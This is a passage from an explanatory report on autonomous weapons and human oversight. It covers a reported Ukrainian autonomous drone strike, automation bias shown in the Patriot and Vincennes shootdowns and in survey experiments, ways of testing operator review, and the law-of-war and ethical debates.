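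In the United States, Anduril offers a group of Altius drones for a single operator to control, which leaves the same question open. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes American programmes as increasing autonomy in sensing and coordination while a person keeps the final decision to attack. If they succeed, each operator will have more aircraft and therefore more potential targets to review, and the final decision will become the bottleneck.

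### Ten drones near Bakhmut

One way to remove the bottleneck is to stop requiring approvals. New Scientist reported on 10 June 2026 that Ukraine had done this in a test about two years earlier, and Ars Technica covered the story the same month. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whom SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) identifies as chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center.

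According to Kokhanovskyy, ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where they switched to what he called "Terminator mode" and began searching for targets and attacking by themselves. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said in an interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). By his account, nobody could see any video. The Ukrainians sent piloted drones afterwards and concluded from what these showed that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kokhanovskyy described the mission as a one-off.

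People chose the area by programming the drones to fly there before the mode switched on. No published account names the person who drew the boundary or explains what that person knew about who was inside it. This gap matters because the boundary was apparently the main limit on the attack. Kokhanovskyy said that everything the drones saw would be killed, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes them as set to destroy anything in a given area. Taken literally, this would include a wounded soldier, a civilian who had stayed behind, or a Ukrainian patrol. The software presumably recognised only certain kinds of object, such as people and vehicles, but that would not have protected any of these people.

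It is doubtful whether this was a swarm. Small Wars Journal calls the ten drones a "small swarm", and Castellanos-Jankiewicz also uses the word, but Kokhanovskyy's published statements don't describe the drones sharing information or dividing targets. His remark about having no connection probably refers to the operator's link to the drones, so they could still have communicated with each other. They could equally have been ten separate munitions with the same instructions, in which case several might have attacked the same truck. Without evidence of coordination, "a group of autonomous drones" is the safer description.

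The evidence for the deaths is also thin. Every account goes back to Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and an official confirmation would be awkward because Ukraine prohibits AI from taking over the final stage of an attack. His account carries some weight because he was admitting to something his government forbids, but a manufacturer also benefits when people believe its technology works. At the same event, officials indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

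The date of the test is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal puts it around the middle of 2024, while SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. The counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian forces were attacking Chasiv Yar.

The later flight by piloted drones is the only check anyone has described. It could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but it could not easily show what had killed the soldiers, because the front line was under constant shelling. Stronger evidence would include the video from that flight, images of the same ground shortly before the attack, and the software itself. Investigators could read code from the Zaporizhzhia wreckage, but nothing comparable is public here.

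If the account is true, the results were modest. Ten drones hit perhaps three targets, and nobody has said how many missed or struck something another drone had already hit. One academic whom New Scientist consulted concluded that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. That is possible, but nobody has said how many Russians were in the area or how many drones a crew of pilots would have lost there. So few hits would indicate poor software if many targets were visible, but working software if the area was nearly empty.

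### Ways to shorten the queue

A force that wants to keep people involved has several ways to handle more candidate targets than one operator can review, but each either requires more staff or leaves less to the operator's judgement.

With batch approval, the operator looks at a group of candidates on one screen and approves them together. If a batch of ten takes a minute, each candidate takes an average of six seconds, and the operator with 60 drones is busy only 40 per cent of the time. However, the operator no longer examines each object separately. If 5 per cent of the candidates are wrong, a batch of ten has a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. An ambulance in the middle of a column is easy to miss when the vehicles around it are obviously military.

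Batch approval works well for a column of trucks, which the operator can see in one picture, but much less well for scattered targets. At four candidates a minute, the software needs two and a half minutes to collect ten, so the first picture is already old when the operator sees it. A sensible interface would let the operator remove one object without rejecting the rest, and never add a vehicle to a batch after the operator has approved it.

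Approval by target class eliminates the queue. An operator or commander authorises, for example, attacks on any rocket launcher in a certain area until six o'clock, and the swarm needs no further approval. Nobody judges whether a particular object is a rocket launcher, or whether children are standing next to it. Under the US directive, approving a class of targets doesn't count as selecting a target, so the swarm becomes an autonomous weapon. The Bakhmut drones were an extreme case because their target class seems to have included everything they could recognise.

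Adding operators preserves the most judgement. If two people share 60 drones, each has the same workload as one person with 30. But this requires more staff, which the swarm was supposed to save, and some coordination. During one OFFSET shift, two commanders split the town between them and deployed 110 vehicles. One felt that this lowered the workload, while the other felt that it raised it because they had to keep each other informed and work out who had caused what near the boundary. With armed drones, two operators might approve separate attacks on the same truck, or one might approve an attack on a truck that the other had just rejected. The software should therefore show every operator the earlier decisions about an object.

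Under a veto-only arrangement, the software attacks after a set time unless somebody objects. One group in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment worked this way, with 30 seconds to stop each arming or firing. Even with only four drones, the group's estimated capacity fell by 36 per cent once the researchers counted waiting time. With 60 drones, the operator can review only three of the four candidate targets that arrive each minute. If attacks need approval, the fourth waits and may escape, but under a veto-only arrangement the swarm attacks it unreviewed. That makes 60 unreviewed attacks an hour, and three of them will be mistakes if 5 per cent of candidates are wrong.

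The force could also change the rule for a full queue. Candidates could expire after a minute and return to the operator with a fresh picture only if a drone still had the object in view. Or the force could fly 60 drones but let only 30 propose targets at any time, while the others relay messages or watch objects the operator has already approved. Some enemy trucks would get away under either rule, but the operator would still have 20 seconds for each one the swarm attacks.

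## How to test whether the operator's review catches errors

Giving an operator twenty seconds to review each target protects people on the ground only if the operator uses that time to find mistakes. An operator with plenty of time may still approve everything, or may reject the software's good proposals along with its bad ones. To test whether the review catches errors, testers have to give operators cases whose correct answers the testers already know, and score the operators and the software together.

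### What a useful review needs

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's human rights committee wrote that a person's mere presence in the loop does not make their involvement meaningful. The committee was discussing automated decisions in civilian life, but its standard also suits weapons. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that the committee wanted reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

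An operator reviewing a proposed attack on a truck could get independent information from a second drone's video or by calling a patrol. The software's confidence score is not independent, because it comes from the same analysis that may be wrong. The operator needs enough time to consult the other source and still stop the attack, and the stop command has to reach the weapon in time. Training has to cover the software's typical mistakes as well as its controls. The operator has authority to refuse only if superiors accept refusals, including the occasional one that lets a real target escape.

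Strength in one of these conditions does not make up for a gap in another. An operator who can see only the software's label gains little from an hour of review, and a perfect second source is useless if the munition hits before anyone can check that source. Policies often overlook such limits. In a 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight, cited by Crick, Green argues that the policies often assume abilities people do not reliably have.

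### How reviewers fail

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite conflicting evidence. An operator may act on wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a bus that the software has labelled a troop carrier. The operator may also overlook something, such as the presence of civilians, because the software did not mark it.

The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, the rejection of software's advice when it is better than one's own judgement. An operator who has seen the software mistake a tractor for a tank may overrule it when it correctly identifies one.

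Operators also pay less attention when their checks rarely find an error. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that kept halting with obscure error messages. Its operators got used to pressing a key to continue, dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses.

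People also lose skills that they seldom use. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice disrupted the plane's speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. A flurry of alerts had made the situation very hard to recognise, but the crash also raised concern that automation was eroding pilots' skills. An operator who has spent a year looking at pictures that software has already labelled may similarly struggle when the labels disappear.

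Better software does not necessarily fix these problems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### What a weak review costs

Suppose a search covers 1,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. The software flags 90 of the targets and, by mistake, 90 other objects. An operator reviews all 180 and passes every real target. The result depends on how many of the false ones the operator rejects:

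| | No review | Operator rejects 20% of false targets | Operator rejects 80% of false targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real targets approved | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong targets approved | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| Share of approved attacks that are wrong | 50% | 44% | 17% |
| Share of proposals approved | 100% | 90% | 60% |

Both operators are in the loop, but one operator's decisions lead to 54 more attacks on the wrong objects than the other's. A count of destroyed enemy vehicles would not show this difference. Neither can do anything about the 10 targets that the software never flagged.

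The results get worse when targets are rare. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 objects are targets and the software errs at the same rates. It flags 9 targets and 99 other objects. The more careful operator still rejects 80 per cent of those 99, which leaves about 20, so more than two-thirds of the approved attacks are on objects that aren't targets. An operator who did well in an exercise full of enemy vehicles may therefore do badly on a road where nearly all the traffic is civilian.

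### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Real threats were rare in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Patriot is an Army air-defence system whose modes range from manual identification to automatic firing that a person can halt. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, its manufacturer has described it as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override", although a person who can override automatic firing is on the loop.

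On 22 March a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a British Tornado jet began descending towards its base in Kuwait. The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

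The British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several reasons for the mistake. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models worldwide and were so broad that the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft's transponder, the device that answers the query, had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for another type of query, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

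*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. That makes the case more worrying for anyone who relies on review, because a crew that followed its Army training still shot down an ally.

Less is public about the other shootdown, on 2 April, which killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18C, according to FlightGlobal. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, covered both shootdowns in a short public summary of a classified report. The summary indicates that the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other, which must have been the F/A-18C, as a ballistic missile.

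The board counted about 41,000 allied flights in the 30-day campaign, compared with nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. It estimated that the 60 or so deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, two wrong firings would be an error rate of one in a million observations. But Breaking Defense counts only 11 Patriot launches, so nearly one launch in five hit an allied aircraft.

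The board recommended more operator involvement and control because it had found the protocol largely automatic. More control alone might not have saved the Tornado, since a crew with the same symbol, missing reply and training would probably still have fired. The crew also needed narrower criteria, the missing codes, a link to headquarters and a reason to doubt the symbol. More automation would have helped in the cockpit, where a warning could have alerted the pilots to the failed transponder. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended such a warning for every type of transponder failure.

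After the shootdowns, an Army general asked researchers to investigate what he saw as a lack of vigilance and "unwarranted trust in automation" among crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Hawley, the psychologist who led the Army's efforts to improve vigilance, concluded (2017) that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

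### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes misread accurate data on Iran Air Flight 655 and shot it down. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting small Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), found that the ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded a steady climb and a transponder code of the type that civilian aircraft use.

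An operator had sent an electronic query as the airliner left the airport, but kept it aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the aircraft flew on. A reply then appeared on a military channel, probably from another aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced an F-14 fighter. A crew member handling tactical information then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the readout on his own console. Someone else called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand in acknowledgement.

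The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat, and he had spent much of that time dealing with the boats. All 290 people on the airliner died. The airliner was at nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired, but several of the crew remembered its altitude as about 7,800 feet.

Medical specialists who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit the story they expect. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but the inquiry could not establish that they reached that view independently. Four people who heard the same claim may provide no more evidence than one. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat, though it was not heading for his ship.

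The Aegis crew trusted a misleading reply on one display and overlooked the correct altitude on another, so the case has elements of both excessive trust and neglect of good data. Kahn and colleagues present it as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The inquiry does not support that account, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that Aegis could not identify aircraft types.

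More automation would probably have helped the crew get the right information. The investigators recommended studying ways to show altitude on the ship's large displays, which lacked it, and to make the query follow the aircraft an operator had selected. It is less clear that automating the decision would have helped. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. But software programmed to attack any approaching unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings could also have fired.

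The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last one may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it would have been decisive.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Accident inquiries cannot establish how often reviewers make such mistakes, because nobody holds an inquiry when a review works. Experiments can measure this, although the best-known one on military identification used civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by shape and practised five times. They then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which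 was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. But these rates measure reliance rather than error, because they also include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants got 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between friend and enemy. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, especially from an AI that the experimenters describe as extensively tested.

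Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were at most 25 years old and had attended university:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
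| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often. Military training may be the reason, but the cadets also took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common, and came from a single selective institution. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and attitudes toward it, but could not separate the effect of training from the effects of survey date and institution.

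The last row of the table probably overstates how often people reject good advice, which it shows happening far more often than following bad advice. The number of trials counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which would include rounds in which participants had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer.

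The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a manufacturer's exaggerated claims could mislead an operator with the same habit.

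The cadets were volunteers who received a small amount of course credit, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The experiment did not test whether people overlook things the software does not flag. About half of the AI's advice was wrong, far more than an armed force should tolerate. If Lyell and Coiera are right that consistent accuracy increases automation bias, operators of a more accurate system might be more likely than the cadets were to follow its rare wrong advice.

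### When a review makes matters worse

The Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage. The Board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design. In such an attack, requiring a person to approve each shot could lead to deaths among the people the battery protects.

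Reviewers also reject real targets. Suppose an operator rejects 80 per cent of false targets and 10 per cent of real ones. With the software from the earlier example, the operator prevents 72 wrong attacks and loses 9 real targets. If better software flags 90 real targets and only 2 false ones, the same operator prevents 1.6 wrong attacks on average and still loses 9 real targets. The review is then worthwhile only if a wrong attack is at least six times as bad as a missed target. That may well be true when the targets are trucks that the force can look for again tomorrow, but not when they are missiles heading for a barracks.

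Review is even less worthwhile when reviewers are tired or overloaded, because they catch fewer mistakes but still take time. In reviewing the Vincennes case, Crist named fatigue and combat stress as the most likely explanation for the false reports that the aircraft was descending. Delay is not always harmful, though, since a short wait would probably have saved the Tornado.

Software can also make its reviewers perform worse. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes healthcare tests in which AI assistance made people slightly better in some situations and much worse in others, because experts often failed to notice and recover from the AI's mistakes. A commander who adds a reviewer without measuring the effect may therefore slow decisions and become more confident in them without reducing mistakes.

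### Designs that help

According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs for reducing automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations can backfire if they are simplistic or hard to follow. A note that a vehicle's "length and wheel pattern match a missile carrier" may persuade an operator without giving them any way to check it.

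In one such design, the operator sees the picture without a label and records "military", "civilian" or "cannot tell" before the software's answer appears. Any disagreement leads to a closer look. Both aircraft experiments used this order for everyone, so they do not show that it works better than giving the advice first. They may also understate automation bias in systems such as Maven, whose yellow boxes are already on the picture when the analyst looks at it. If operators see only pictures that the software has flagged, they know it has detected something even when the label is hidden, unless the force mixes in some unflagged pictures.

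Displays can also show uncertainty, so that operators know where to spend their time. Suppose the software gives 100 of its 180 proposals a high confidence score and the other 80 a low one, and that 20 of the high-scoring proposals and 70 of the low-scoring ones are false. An operator with an hour could spend 10 seconds on each high-scoring proposal and about 32 seconds on each of the others. But if the operator approves every high-scoring proposal without checking it, 20 wrong attacks go ahead, more than the careful operator in the earlier example approved in total.

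A second reviewer can catch most of the errors the first misses if the two work independently. If each rejects 80 per cent of the 90 false targets and their mistakes are unrelated, about 4 get past both. If the second reviewer sees the first's approval and goes along with it, 18 still get through.

### A test plan

Testers should score the software alone, the operators alone and the two together on the same cases. The combined score is the one missing from the Air Force's DASH results. The participants should be ordinary crews rather than people who developed the system, as the OFFSET commanders had.

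The most important test cases are planted false targets. After the Vincennes disaster, the investigators suggested flying some of the target drones in missile exercises on airliner routes, with civilian transponder codes, close to simulated enemies. A test of ground targeting could include a bus that resembles a troop carrier. It could also include a school that the map still marks as part of a military base, as reportedly happened at Minab, to show whether operators check any source besides the map. Some pictures should contain civilians whom the software has not marked, and some real targets should have low scores, to show whether operators reject sound advice. These tests belong in simulations and controlled exercises, because an operator may approve a planted target.

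Planted false targets should be rare, since operators who expect half the proposals to be false will be unusually suspicious. But testers need enough of them across all the crews to estimate the miss rate. If operators catch 20 out of 20, their long-run miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If they catch 60 out of 60, that limit falls to 5 per cent.

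Testers should then make the conditions worse. They can freeze the video for half a minute, delay the operator's commands or cut the link to headquarters, and record whether crews refuse more proposals or approve them on less information. They can also secretly switch to a less accurate version of the software and time how long crews take to notice. Joint Activity Testing, a method AI Frontiers describes, similarly measures how people perform when the AI does well, moderately and badly. Comparing the first hour of a shift with the last would reveal fatigue, and adding a competing task would show how operators perform when their attention is divided, as it was on the Vincennes. Occasional sessions without the software would show whether operators are losing their skills.

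The first test should take place before a force commits to buying the system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, calls for certification before the contract award, so that the military and Congress can review design choices and know where the system is likely to fail. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) supports early review, tracing the Vincennes and Patriot accidents partly to decisions that procurement officials and contractors made during software development. Crews should repeat the test after any significant update, because they may have learned to spot mistakes that the new version no longer makes.

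Someone also has to act on the results. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot's electronic query system had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix.

### Warning signs in service

Once a system is in use, its records can reveal a weak review without a new trial. Each sign may have an innocent explanation that a reviewer can check:

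| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators approve nearly every proposal | The software makes very few mistakes | A separate team examines a random sample of proposals |
| Reviews take only a few seconds | The cases are obvious | See whether doubtful cases take longer |
| Operators miss planted false targets | Nobody could have recognised them from the available data | Give the same data to specialists with more time |
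| Approvals continue at the same rate when links fail | Crews have another source | Ask which source they used for each approval |
| Crews never practise an abort | The weapon has no abort function | Read the manual, and correct any document that promises one |

An approval rate means little without knowing how many proposals are false. Dividing the share of proposals that operators reject by the share that are false gives the highest proportion of errors they could be catching. If operators approve 98 per cent and half of all proposals are false, they catch at most 2 ÷ 50, or 4 per cent, of the errors. If 5 per cent are false, they catch at most 40 per cent, and if 1 per cent are false, they could be catching all of them.

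Review times should also be judged against how hard each target is to identify. At 20 seconds each, as reported for Lavender, 180 reviews take an hour, while at three seconds each they take nine minutes. Three seconds is hardly enough to consult a second source. An operator may sensibly dismiss an obvious tractor in that time, but should take longer over a vehicle half hidden under a tree.

Crews should practise timed aborts without knowing in advance which attack will go wrong. In the earlier example of a 20-second dive, the abort window was 14 seconds, or 3 seconds if a bus appeared late. If trained crews typically need 6 seconds, they can usually abort in the first case but not in the second. Without timed practice, neither the crew nor the lawyer who relied on the abort when approving the weapon knows how long the crew needs.

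## Law, policy and responsibility for an attack

A legal adviser who knows a weapon's error rate and abort window still has to decide whether an attack with it would be lawful. The law of war regulates attacks mainly through Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It has no rule about humans in or on the loop. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I but accepts its main principles on attacks as binding.

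### What attackers have to do

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A truck carrying an army's rockets qualifies, but it loses that status once the army sells it to a civilian business. Attackers also may not target soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one.

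When an attack on a lawful target could harm civilians nearby, the rule of proportionality prohibits it if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so the outcome alone neither proves a violation nor excuses a reckless attack. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but weighing the harm to them against the value of the target requires knowing what the commander is trying to achieve that day.

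Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

A state that develops or buys a new weapon has to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Only a minority of states are known to have a standing procedure for these reviews. The United States conducts them under its own rules.

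### Why one decision can cover many engagements

These duties fall on people. The treaty requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. It defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary and does not limit an attack to one shot or one target. A commander can order an artillery barrage of a hundred shells with a single decision. By the same reasoning, a commander could send a swarm against a tank brigade with a single decision, as long as they knew enough about the area to apply the rules to everything the swarm might hit.

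The Red Cross draws a stricter conclusion from the same duties. To verify targets and weigh harm, people must know what the weapon will strike, and roughly when and where. Someone who knows only a target profile and a search area cannot make those judgements about a particular strike.

The disagreement is about how much one decision can cover. An officer who shells a trench for ten minutes knows something about the trench, but one who lets drones hunt for trucks over 300 square kilometres for two hours is guessing who will be driving there. Somewhere between these cases the attacker no longer knows enough, and the treaty does not specify where.

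The law can require human approval for some attacks but not others. If civilian trucks share the road with the target and an operator could reliably recognise them, asking the operator for approval is a feasible precaution, and the attacker has to take it. Requiring approval for each shot at rockets over an empty sea would probably protect no one.

### One attack that changes after launch

Suppose a crew launches a munition at a military truck parked 12 minutes' flight away. Drone video shows no civilians within reach of the blast, and the commander reasonably judges the attack lawful. Eight minutes after launch, a bus with 20 passengers breaks down beside the truck.

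If the operator sees the bus in time, the operator fairly clearly has to abort unless the truck is extraordinarily important, because the expected harm is now far greater. This applies whether the operator approved this target or is only supervising a weapon that found it.

If the link has failed, nobody knows about the bus, so nobody has ignored a duty to cancel. The lawyer then has to examine the decision to launch. Suppose traffic records show that, at that time of day, civilians come within the blast radius during one 12-minute period in ten. The commander could not have assumed that the risk was zero, and a munition that arrived in two minutes would have reduced it to less than one in fifty. If both munitions were available and there was no reason to prefer the slower one, the commander would struggle to show that the crew had taken every feasible precaution. The same applies if a drone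 on a fibre-optic cable could have carried out the attack.

The legal position is less clear if the munition's software correctly identifies the bus on camera but its designers never programmed it to turn away from buses. The better approach is to hold the state to its earlier duties, because if the weapon could already recognise a bus, programming it to abort was probably feasible. The danger may never have become "apparent" in the legal sense, because no person saw it, but that reading would let a force escape the duty to cancel by keeping people away from the sensor data.

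If the truck drives off, a baker's van parks in its place, and the munition hits the van, it has destroyed a civilian object that nobody meant to attack. Whether anyone broke the law depends on what the crew knew, or should have known, about how well the software distinguishes vans from military trucks.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In his 2007 article "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be blamed for some attacks by autonomous weapons. He imagines a machine, sophisticated enough to act for its own reasons, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. His premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

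The programmers may have warned that the machine could behave unexpectedly, and they could not foresee what it would learn. The commander did not order the bombing and could not control the machine's choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such a machine. He compares it to sending child soldiers into battle, who act beyond their officers' full control but are not fully responsible for what they do.

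The argument depends on a machine being autonomous enough to relieve its commander of blame but not enough to bear blame itself. Today's munitions do not seem to fit that description. The software in the Molniya that crashed in Zaporizhzhia recognised objects, and nothing suggests that it acted for reasons of its own. Testers can measure how often such software makes mistakes, even though nobody can predict each one. A commander who knows that a munition mistakes one civilian truck in 200 for a military one, and still launches it into heavy traffic, knowingly risks other people's lives.

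Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made a related reply in 2016, comparing such weapons with other engineered products, for which people set a tolerable rate of failure. Those who set the rate too high, or use a product that exceeds it, are responsible for the result. Some deaths will still occur within the limit without anyone being at fault. Sparrow would presumably object to those deaths, but ordinary shells and missiles also cause deaths for which no one is at fault.

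There is also a narrower legal gap. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who was merely careless may face no criminal charge. The state is responsible for its forces' violations and may owe compensation, but holding it responsible does not identify the person whose mistake caused the deaths.

Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee that anyone will answer for an error. A Patriot crew decided to fire at a British Tornado in 2003, and US Central Command found no negligence. Operators can also be blamed unfairly. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled goes wrong. This could easily happen to an officer who has 20 seconds to approve a strike, based on a map that someone else failed to update. Records of who set the search area, who accepted the software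 version and what the operator saw would make it easier to assign blame fairly.

### The dignity objection

Some critics would object even to a machine that never made a mistake and whose commander accepted full responsibility. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines lacking morality and mortality should not have power over life and death. A soldier can understand what killing someone means and may show mercy where the law does not require it, while software only matches measurements of the victim to a profile.

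The usual reply is that a shell does not understand anything either, and the gunner who fires it at map coordinates may never think about the individuals there. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher similarly argued that autonomous weapons threaten dignity no more than other weapons do. People in a war zone might also prefer whichever weapon was least likely to kill them.

Heyns's supporters can answer that the gunner still chose to fire at that place and could have refused. But somebody also chose to launch the munition that selects its own target, so the difference is in how closely anyone considered the particular victim. Heyns's objection is therefore strongest against weapons that select people by profile and hardly applies to a gun that shoots down rockets. It also counts against some attacks with a person in the loop, because an officer who spends a few seconds confirming a name on a list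 has hardly considered that person's life.

### Whether accurate machines would spare civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, because a machine feels no fear or anger and does not need to shoot first to save itself. It could wait until a suspect clearly raised a rifle, even if waiting meant losing its chance to fire. The White House made a similar claim about military AI in June 2026, writing that it can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians".

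The software in some weapons could well perform better than a frightened soldier. That is not enough to justify removing the operator, because the same software might do better still with a competent person checking it.

The harm from mistaken strikes also depends on the number of attacks. Suppose software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, from 4 to 2 per cent, but lets a force attack 300 targets instead of 100. The number of wrong strikes then rises from 4 to 6. Each of the 300 attacks may be lawful, since the law applies to each attack separately. Whether the extra harm is worth it depends on what the additional attacks achieve, for instance whether they shorten the war.

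### What governments and campaigners want

The Red Cross has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons, but limit their types of target and the duration, area and scale of their use. They could be used only where there are no civilians, and under supervision that allows people to intervene in time. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban weapons that target people and to require "meaningful human control" over the rest. Either proposal would probably still allow a ship's Phalanx to shoot at missiles.

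The United States holds that the existing law of war applies to these weapons and that "appropriate levels of human judgment" are the right standard. It has also argued that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties, in which case a broad ban might do harm. According to the legal news service Jurist, it favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions at the 2026 review conference in Geneva. Russia maintained at the conference that existing law already governs autonomous technologies. It also cited an earlier paper in which it had argued that talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

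Most governments at the conference disagreed, saying that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The existing rules do apply, as the attack on the parked truck illustrates. But they do not specify how long one human decision may remain in effect or how large an area it may cover, and new rules could set those limits.

### The Geneva review conference

The conference brought together the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a legally binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is a large majority, although openness to negotiation is a weaker commitment than support. But the convention works by consensus, so the United States, Russia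 and other military powers were able to block a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

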